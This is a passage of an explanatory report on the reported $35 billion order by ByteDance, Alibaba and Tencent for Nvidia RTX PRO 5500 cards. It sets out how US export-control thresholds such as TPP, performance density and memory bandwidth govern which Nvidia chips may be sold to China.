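# The $35 billion Chinese order for Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards

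## The reported order and the background to it

On 20 October 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that three Chinese internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for modern AI. The cards cost about $11,400 each, or more than $35 billion in total at list price. Nvidia had told its customers that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders.

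The RTX PRO 5500 is a card for professional desktop computers. Nvidia sells far stronger chips for AI, but since 2022 the US government has restricted their export to China, out of concern that they would speed up the country's AI work and help its military. The RTX PRO 5500 is weak enough to meet the export rules but is still among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies can buy.

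### What Reuters reported

Reuters relied on three unnamed people. Two described the size of the order and the price per card, and all three described Nvidia's warning about delivery, according to the Reuters text in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At $11,400 apiece, $35 billion pays for about 3.07 million cards. That sum covers only the cards, not the servers, networking and electricity they would need. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026).

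Nvidia gave its warning because Chinese demand far exceeded the number of cards it planned to make. Two sources put orders from all Chinese customers at more than six million cards. One source said Nvidia could produce at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said Nvidia's partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for. These figures all come from anonymous sources. A report in November put the share Nvidia could deliver even lower.

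The order was for cards that Nvidia had not yet shipped. Customers could expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. The buyers meant to use the cards mainly for inference, which Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* describes as running trained models to produce chatbot responses.

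### Nvidia and the three buyers

Nvidia designs chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Nvidia started in 1993 with graphics chips for video games. In the 2010s AI researchers found that the same kind of chip was very good at running neural networks, and Nvidia's products became the field's standard equipment. Jensen Huang, the co-founder who led the company until November 2026, said that US restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

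ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, which both depend on recommendation models to pick the next video for each viewer. The company also develops its own language models and runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* cites three people with direct knowledge of ByteDance's purchases, who said it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. It had more than a billion users to serve, and it hoarded chips because it feared Washington would suddenly cut off the supply.

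Alibaba began in online shopping and now also runs China's largest cloud business. It rents computing power to other companies, so it needs chips for them as well as for itself. It also develops Qwen, a family of AI models, many of which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Free Press Journal reports more than three billion Qwen downloads.

Tencent runs WeChat, the app that people in China use for messages, payments and much of their other daily business, and is one of the world's largest video-game companies. It also has a cloud business, a family of AI models called Hunyuan and a chatbot called Yuanbao, and it uses AI to choose which advertisements people see.

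All three companies build AI models and run them for enormous numbers of people every day. Building a model and running it put different demands on a chip.

### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same arithmetic for millions of points on a screen. Running an AI model involves similar work. A language model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer multiplies a numerical version of the user's request by those weights, layer by layer. A graphics card is a circuit board that holds a GPU, its memory and its power supply circuits.

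Training is the computation that builds a model. The model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers repeat this over a vast amount of text until the model can predict how a passage continues. Later stages use the same basic procedure to train the model to follow instructions or solve problems. No single chip could pretrain a leading model in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. These must keep exchanging results, so slow connections can leave fast chips idle.

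Inference is using a trained model to answer questions. The model's weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though a popular service must produce a great many answers. Requests from different users are largely independent, so a company can spread them over many separate machines. However, a model too large for one card has to run on several at once, and then the connections between them matter again.

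Nvidia makes different products for AI data centres and desktop workstations. Its data-centre accelerators, such as the H200 and B300, are designed for AI in large clusters, with very fast memory and high-speed connections between chips. A workstation card, such as the RTX PRO 5500, goes into a powerful desktop computer, where an engineer might use it to simulate airflow or a film studio might use it to render a scene. A company can also put workstation cards into servers and run AI on them, but Nvidia designed the cards for another purpose.

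### Memory, and why its speed matters

The amount of memory on a card limits how large a model it can hold. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* that the RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes, compared with 32 on the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Both cards have 21,760 of the small arithmetic units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores.

Memory bandwidth is a different quantity. It is the amount of data that a chip can read from its own memory each second, and in inference it often sets the pace. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a simple model whose weights fill 40 gigabytes and which uses all of them for every token. Before each new token the chip has to read through the full 40 gigabytes. Lilly gives the card's bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, so the number of complete readings it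 can make in a second is at most

1,398 ÷ 40 ≈ 35.

With this method, a single user would get at most about 35 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Operators raise total output by serving many users at once, since reading the weights once can then produce a token for each user. Many newer models also use only part of their weights for each token, so there is less to read.

The type of memory largely determines the bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. It is fast, expensive and hard to make, and Nvidia uses it in data-centre accelerators. GDDR7, the memory on the RTX PRO 5500, is cheaper. Its chips sit separately around the processor on the circuit board, and their connection to it is much narrower. PNY, one of Nvidia's hardware partners, lists 416 data lines for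 the card, which Lilly suspects might be a misprint for 448. A single stack of recent HBM has at least 1,024, and an accelerator carries several stacks. Each GDDR7 line is faster than an HBM line, but not by enough to make up for the smaller number of lines.

### What a sale to China requires

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for chips and decides on licence applications. Nvidia cannot sell the B300 to Chinese buyers. BIS reviews exports of the older H200 case by case and attaches conditions. Chips below certain performance thresholds can go to China without an individual licence.

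Even with Washington's approval, Beijing also has to tolerate the purchase. Soon after Nvidia reached a deal with President Trump that allowed it to sell AI chips in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. The regulator cited data security, according to three people who spoke to Liu for *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*.

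The H200 faced the same obstacle in 2026. The United States eased its licensing policy for the chip in January and then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including the three that later ordered the RTX PRO 5500. Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted China to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that as a result about 600,000 H200 chips sat in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

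Even if both governments allow the sale, Nvidia must have cards to sell. TSMC can process a limited number of silicon wafers, and capacity that Nvidia uses for one product is not available for another. Stan reported that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to devote much of its TSMC capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. In October 2026, supply looked like the hardest of these conditions to meet for the RTX PRO 5500.

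### Timeline, September to early December 2026

- 14 September: Lilly reports that Nvidia has put the RTX PRO 5500 on its website without a press release.
- 9 October: Tansun Technology, a Chinese provider of financial technology, announces a deal for 20,000 of the cards, and its shares close up 12.38 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs*.
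- 13 October: Tansun discloses the purchase in a stock-exchange filing and warns that shortages or foreign technology rules could delay or shrink the delivery, as Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, relates.
- 20 October: Reuters reports the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.
- Early November: Chinese orders stand at $70 billion and Nvidia can fill only 1 percent of them, according to a report that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relays.
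- 9 November: Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia is imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad.
- Week of 9 November: Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive, and Colette Kress takes over as interim chief.
- 17 November: Kress tells investors that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October and has stopped shipping them.
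- 17 November: Nvidia has warned customers that a new interim rule from the Commerce Department could expose them to lawsuits if they serve Chinese clients, reports Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.
- 26 November: Weimob, a Chinese commerce and marketing company, plans to buy about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards for a computing cluster and to lease out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).
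- 26 November: Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relays a report that Nvidia has halted shipments of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.
- 1 December: Nvidia is expanding its export-compliance programmes and creating three senior posts to run them, reports Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

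## How US rules decide which Nvidia chips may be sold to China

The thresholds for AI chips are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catalogue of controlled goods. The full entry appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that took effect in February 2025. BIS has since amended the surrounding rules, most recently in November 2026. Neither its summary of the November rule, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), nor the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions new thresholds.

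Paragraph a of the entry covers the fastest processors, and paragraph b covers a band of slower ones. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. If the memory is in the same package as a processor, BIS generally treats the whole package as a processor. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so an exporter needs a licence or a licence exception to send it anything on this list.

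### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips spend most of their time on one operation, the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. BIS takes the theoretical peak number of these operations that a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and calls it MacTOPS. From this it calculates total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The 2 is there because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed listed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out that gain. In an example from BIS, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers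 has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP.

Many chips work with several bit lengths, and the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The TPP calculation uses the chip's ordinary, or dense, speed. Manufacturers often also advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. On recent Nvidia chips, the sparse speed is usually twice the dense speed.

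A chip's TPP depends only on its peak arithmetic performance, not on how much memory it has or how fast it can read that memory. This omission later became important for the H20.

The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. BIS measures die area in square millimetres and counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in almost all advanced processors. Memory dies do not count, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's density by adding them.

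Without a limit on performance density, a Chinese company could buy many small, efficient chips, each below the TPP limit, and link them into a system as fast as one made of larger chips. These small chips have a high performance density because they get a lot of speed from each square millimetre.

### The thresholds for data-centre chips

The thresholds in paragraphs a and b overlap, and they are easier to follow in a table. For a chip that Nvidia designs or markets for data centres, they work out as follows:

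| TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Paragraph a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Paragraph a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Paragraph b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Paragraph b |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Outside both |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Outside both |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Outside both |

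The 4,800 threshold is just below the TPP of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator of 2020. Nvidia's published figure of 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second gives the A100 a TPP of 4,992.

A data-centre chip can have a TPP of almost 4,800 and still fall outside both paragraphs, but only if it uses a very large area of silicon. To reach 2,400 with a density below 1.6, a chip needs more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres of logic. The machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 860 square millimetres at once, so the designer would have to join two very large dies to get half the speed of an A100. For Nvidia, the practical limit for a data-centre chip is therefore a TPP of just under 2,400.

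An exporter may be able to ship a data-centre chip in paragraph b to China without an individual licence under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS in advance, and BIS can allow the shipment or require a licence application. NAC does not cover data-centre chips in paragraph a.

### Chips for other uses

A note to the entry sets much looser limits for chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters." Paragraphs a and b do not apply to such a chip if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density.

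This is why a workstation card can legally go to China when a data-centre chip of the same speed cannot. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and a die of 700 square millimetres has a density of 4,700 ÷ 700 ≈ 6.7. If Nvidia sells it for data centres, it falls under paragraph a, because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. If Nvidia designs and markets it for workstations, neither paragraph applies. In practice, a workstation chip can be about twice as fast as a data-centre chip and still avoid the licence requirement.

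Paragraph a also applies to gaming and workstation chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Their exporters can try to use the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which isn't available for data-centre chips of the same speed. A second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers exports to certain other destinations and requires no advance notice.

The entry does not define "designed or marketed" or set a numerical test for it. Nvidia makes the first judgement about its own product, as US exporters generally do, and BIS can disagree. The wording concerns what the manufacturer designed and how it promotes the product, so a customer does not turn workstation cards into data-centre chips just by putting them in a data centre. This matters for an order of millions of cards from internet companies, which do not need that many workstations.

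Another note extends the exemption to equipment that contains the chip. BIS has separate entries for computers and other products containing 3A090 chips, but a chip that is exempt as a non-data-centre product does not bring a server under them. The thresholds apply to each chip, with no limit on how many a buyer may have.

Other controls can still block a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports to, among others, military users and companies on its blacklist, the Entity List. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the first of these chip controls, also restricted certain items intended for a supercomputer in China.

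BIS is stricter when the exporter is a chip factory or packaging company, because a Chinese company could design an AI accelerator, order it from TSMC and describe it as something harmless. The exporter must presume that any advanced logic chip falls under paragraph a and is for data centres. Under the February 2025 text, it could overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and density from a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. It could also show that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that the factory packaged it outside China and other D:5 countries or an approved company did the packaging. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate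 parent has its headquarters. The presumption binds only factories and packaging companies, so it does not apply to Nvidia when it exports a finished card.

### A worked example: the GeForce RTX 4090

Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090 in 2022 as its top gaming card. Its marketing material gives a speed of 1,321 trillion AI operations per second. This is the sparse speed for 8-bit numbers, so the first step is to halve it, which gives a dense speed of about 660.6 trillion. The TPP is then

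660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285.

Multiplying the card's top dense speed for 16-bit numbers, 330.3 trillion operations per second, by 16 gives the same result.

The RTX 4090's TPP is about 10 percent over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia sells the card to gamers, and the licence for its GeForce drivers restricts their use in data centres, but neither fact exempts a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 therefore falls under paragraph a, and an exporter needs an export licence or the NAC exception to send it to China.

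Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version for the Chinese market. The original card has 16,384 active CUDA cores and the RTX 4090D has 14,592, with a matching cut in the specialised units that do most of the AI arithmetic. Both cards have the same rated clock speed, so the new TPP is about

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,707.

That is 2 percent below the limit. The die is about 609 square millimetres, so the RTX 4090D's performance density is about 7.7. A data-centre chip with these figures would need a licence. Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090D to Chinese gamers without a licence because it had removed about a ninth of the card's computing units and did not market it for data centres.

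### The H20 and the limit on bandwidth

Nvidia tried to do the same for data centres with the H20, which belongs to the Hopper family, like the far faster H100 and H200. According to Nvidia, the H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, also below the relevant limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside paragraphs a and b, even though Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

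Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's but left it with very fast memory. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the original H100. Reading the weights from memory often limits how fast a language model writes text, so the H20 was much better at inference than its TPP would indicate.

At first, Chinese companies showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips. Early in 2025 they began to order more H20s to run models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose releases had just become very popular, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. Buyers also had reason to hurry because many observers expected the new Trump administration to restrict the chip.

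On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's securities filing. The requirement also covered other D:5 countries, and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to an extract in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*.

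The licence requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The government had thus begun to restrict memory and interconnect bandwidth, neither of which is included in TPP. It notified companies directly and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so a chip that 3A090 didn't cover could now need a licence.

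Nvidia's filing uses the H20 as the benchmark and contains no numerical limits. The Financial Times reported specific limits that month, based on a notice Intel sent to its Chinese customers. Intel said it would need a licence for a chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined.

These limits are well below the H20's bandwidth, so they do not quite match the wording in Nvidia's filing, but Nvidia's later products suggest that it designs chips to stay under them. In August 2025 it introduced a Chinese version of its top gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344. That same month Reuters reported that the RTX 6000D, a reduced card Nvidia was preparing for China, would have 1,398, just below a limit of 1,400. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same bandwidth as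 the RTX 6000D.

Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge because of the licence requirement, and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). The new controls also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from AMD, whose shares fell 7.6 percent.

In July 2025 the administration changed course and told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20. The following month Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

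### Case-by-case review for the H200

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January.

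The H200 still needs a licence. What changed is how BIS treats the application. Until January it applied a presumption of denial, under which it refuses an application unless there is an unusually strong reason to grant it. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip meets two technical limits:

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The second limit counts all memory connected to the chip, whether HBM or the GDDR type found on graphics cards. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

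Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832, and its memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits just above that chip's figures.

The H200's TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped nine months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controls should change with the technology and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen America's technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

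Several of the many conditions protect American buyers. Nvidia has to certify that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users. The combined TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could send at most 400,000 to China and Macau.

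A second group of conditions covers who will use the chips. Nvidia must confirm that they are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, since a cloud company could rent the chips to someone who would not get a licence. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud provider needs BIS's approval to give the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the licence application.

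Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China. They would presumably face a 25 percent import tariff on arrival, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The tariff took effect on the same day as the BIS rule and matches the fee Trump had announced.

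The route also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If ByteDance wanted H200s for a data centre in another country, Nvidia's application would still face a presumption of denial, because ByteDance has its headquarters in China. BIS expected the new policy to produce only about 100 additional licence applications a year.

The B300 exceeds both limits for this route, so BIS applies the presumption of denial. According to Nvidia's published figures, the chip performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of around 36,000, and its score for 4-bit numbers is higher still. Its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Slower memory alone would not qualify the chip, since its TPP would still be far above 21,000.

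### Four years of reduced chips

Nvidia has repeatedly responded to new US rules by designing chips that fall just outside them. The first thresholds, set in October 2022, applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure very similar to TPP and had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and the H100's from 900 to 400. The modified chips, called the A800 and H800, kept most of the originals' AI performance. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

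The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with the present paragraphs a and b, which do not depend on link speed, so both chips then needed a licence. Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power but kept fast links and memory, which the April 2025 notice restricted. For the RTX 6000D, Nvidia used GDDR7 memory instead of HBM.

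| US measure | Nvidia's chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | What became of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on speed and links combined | A800 and H800 | Links between chips | The October 2023 rule required a licence |
| October 2023: TPP and performance density | H20 | Arithmetic speed | The US required a licence in April 2025, then relented; China discouraged purchases |
| October 2023: TPP ceiling for gaming cards | RTX 4090D | Number of active cores | Nvidia sold it in China and replaced it with the RTX 5090D in 2025 |
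| April 2025: memory and interconnect bandwidth | RTX 6000D | Memory bandwidth | China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying it in September 2025, the Financial Times reported |
| January 2026: case-by-case review | H200, without a special version | Nothing | China restricted imports, and Nvidia stopped shipments |

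## The RTX PRO 5500 and its export status

The RTX PRO 5500 uses the GB202, Nvidia's largest Blackwell chip for graphics cards, which is also used in the GeForce RTX 5090. The chip has 192 blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with 128 CUDA cores for general arithmetic and four tensor cores, specialised units that do most of the computation in AI. Few chips this large are made without a defect, so Nvidia disables some of the SMs and sells cards with different numbers of active SMs.

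The RTX PRO 5500 has 170 active SMs, which give it 21,760 CUDA cores and 680 tensor cores. According to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, the RTX 5090 has the same configuration, while the more expensive RTX PRO 6000 has 188 active SMs, the RTX 6000D has 156 and the RTX PRO 5000 has 110.

The two 170-SM cards differ mainly in memory. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, in 28 modules of 3 gigabytes each spread across both sides of the board. The memory can detect and correct its own errors, which matters in long professional calculations. An operator can split the card into two isolated halves with 42 gigabytes each (中华网, *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场*, 2026). The card draws up to 600 watts and comes with air or liquid cooling. It has four DisplayPort outputs for monitors, which accelerators such as the H200 lack.

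The card plugs into a PCIe 5.0 x16 slot, the standard slot for graphics cards, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). The slot carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia's accelerators also have NVLink, a much faster direct connection between chips. ServerNews lists no NVLink for the RTX PRO 5500, and Nvidia's other GB202 cards don't have it either, so several cards working on one model must exchange data through their PCIe slots.

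### Comparison with other Nvidia products

The table gives dense speeds for 8-bit numbers, which all six products can process. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Maximum power | Fastest link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | No rating at launch; below 600 if it meets the workstation limit | 600 W | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
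| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | 838 | 575 W | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
| RTX 6000D | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | Not confirmed; below 600 if it meets the workstation limit | Not confirmed | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
| H20 | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 | 296 | 400 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 | 1,979 | 700 W | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| B300 | 288 GB HBM | 8,000 | About 4,500 | Up to 1,400 W | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |

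The RTX PRO 5500 has nearly as much memory as the H20 but reads it about a third as fast. If its speed is just under the workstation limit, it can do about twice as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The H200 would still do more than three times as much arithmetic per second as the RTX PRO 5500, and its link speed is seven times as high.

### Total processing performance

Nvidia's specifications for the RTX PRO 5500, as ServerNews and 中华网 reported them at launch, do not include an AI speed, although Nvidia lists one near the top of the specification tables for the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 5000. Without it, nobody outside the company can calculate the card's exact TPP, but the other two cards give a range.

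Nvidia rates the RTX PRO 6000 at 4,000 "AI TOPS", or trillion operations per second. In its datasheet for the RTX PRO 5000, Nvidia (2026) defines AI TOPS as the speed for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. BIS counts dense speed, so the first step is to halve the rating. The second is to multiply by the bit length:

4,000 ÷ 2 × 4 = 8,000.

The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the GB202 processes them half as fast. The RTX PRO 5000, rated at 2,064 AI TOPS, has a TPP of 4,128.

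Scaling each result to 170 SMs gives two estimates for the RTX PRO 5500:

- from the RTX PRO 6000: 8,000 × 170 ÷ 188 ≈ 7,230
- from the RTX PRO 5000: 4,128 × 170 ÷ 110 ≈ 6,380

The second estimate is lower mainly because the RTX PRO 5000 is limited to 300 watts and runs its chip more slowly. The RTX 5090's rating of 3,352 AI TOPS gives a TPP of 6,704, which is between the two estimates.

All of these figures are above 4,800, the limit for a workstation card. An RTX PRO 5500 with its tensor cores at full speed would exceed that limit by a third to a half, so it would fall under paragraph a.

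Nvidia can get under the limit without removing cores. Its RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, has the same 21,760 CUDA cores as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia slowed the card's AI arithmetic and rates it at only 2,375 AI TOPS. Its TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, or 1 percent below the limit. The CUDA cores can stay at full speed because they are much slower at this kind of work. On the RTX 5090, they perform about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 3,350.

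To meet the limit in the same way, the RTX PRO 5500 would need a rating below 2,400 AI TOPS, which is 25 to 34 percent less than its tensor cores could otherwise deliver. Nvidia probably did something similar with the RTX 6000D, which it designed for China under the same rules. At full speed, that card's 156 SMs would give a TPP of roughly 5,850 to 6,640, also above the limit.

Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* describes the RTX PRO 5500's performance as comparable to the RTX 5090's. That may be right for graphics, but the article infers it from the core count, which would be the same even if Nvidia had slowed the tensor cores. The card is also sold outside China, unlike the RTX 5090D and RTX 6000D. TechRadar found it at an American reseller, SHI Government Solutions, for $17,999. If Nvidia sells one version worldwide and has slowed it to satisfy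 the export rules, American customers get the slower card too.

Nvidia could also legally sell a faster card to China under the NAC exception or an individual licence, but both would give BIS a chance to stop the sale. It seems more likely that Nvidia slowed the tensor cores, since it has done so before and this avoids the need for permission. An official AI rating would show whether it did.

### Performance density

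Nvidia gives the area of the GB202 as 750 square millimetres, while HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell Specs* has 762. With Nvidia's figure and a TPP just below 4,800, the card's performance density is

4,800 ÷ 750 = 6.4.

The card's density at full speed would be between 8.5 and 9.6, but this would matter only if BIS treated the card as a data-centre chip. Nvidia would then have to reduce the TPP to below 4,440 (5.92 × 750) just to move the card from paragraph a to paragraph b, and to below 2,400 to take it out of both.

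### Memory bandwidth

The card's memory bandwidth is only 0.14 percent below the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second in Intel's April 2025 notice. The way Nvidia set up the memory suggests this was deliberate, though it could be a coincidence.

The 28 memory modules support Lilly's suspicion that the card has 448 data lines, not the 416 that PNY lists. A GDDR7 module normally uses 32 lines, and two modules on opposite sides of a board can share them, so 28 modules need 14 × 32 = 448 lines. To reach 1,398 gigabytes per second, each line has to carry about 25 gigabits per second. On the RTX 5090 each line carries 28. At that speed the RTX PRO 5500 would have a bandwidth of

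448 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,568 gigabytes per second,

which is well over 1,400. The division by 8 converts bits to bytes.

Nvidia also slows memory for reasons other than export rules. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has 512 memory lines and, according to an HP product list, a bandwidth of 1,613 gigabytes per second, or about 25.2 gigabits per second per line. Even at that speed per line, the RTX PRO 5500 would reach 1,411 gigabytes per second, slightly over the limit.

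The card is further below the other limits in Intel's notice. Its PCIe slot carries 128 gigabytes per second, far below the input and output limit of 1,100. The slot and memory bandwidth together total 1,526, below the combined limit of 1,700. The card also passes if BIS uses the H20 as the benchmark, as Nvidia's filing indicated, because the H20 has almost three times the bandwidth.

### Who decides whether the card is exempt

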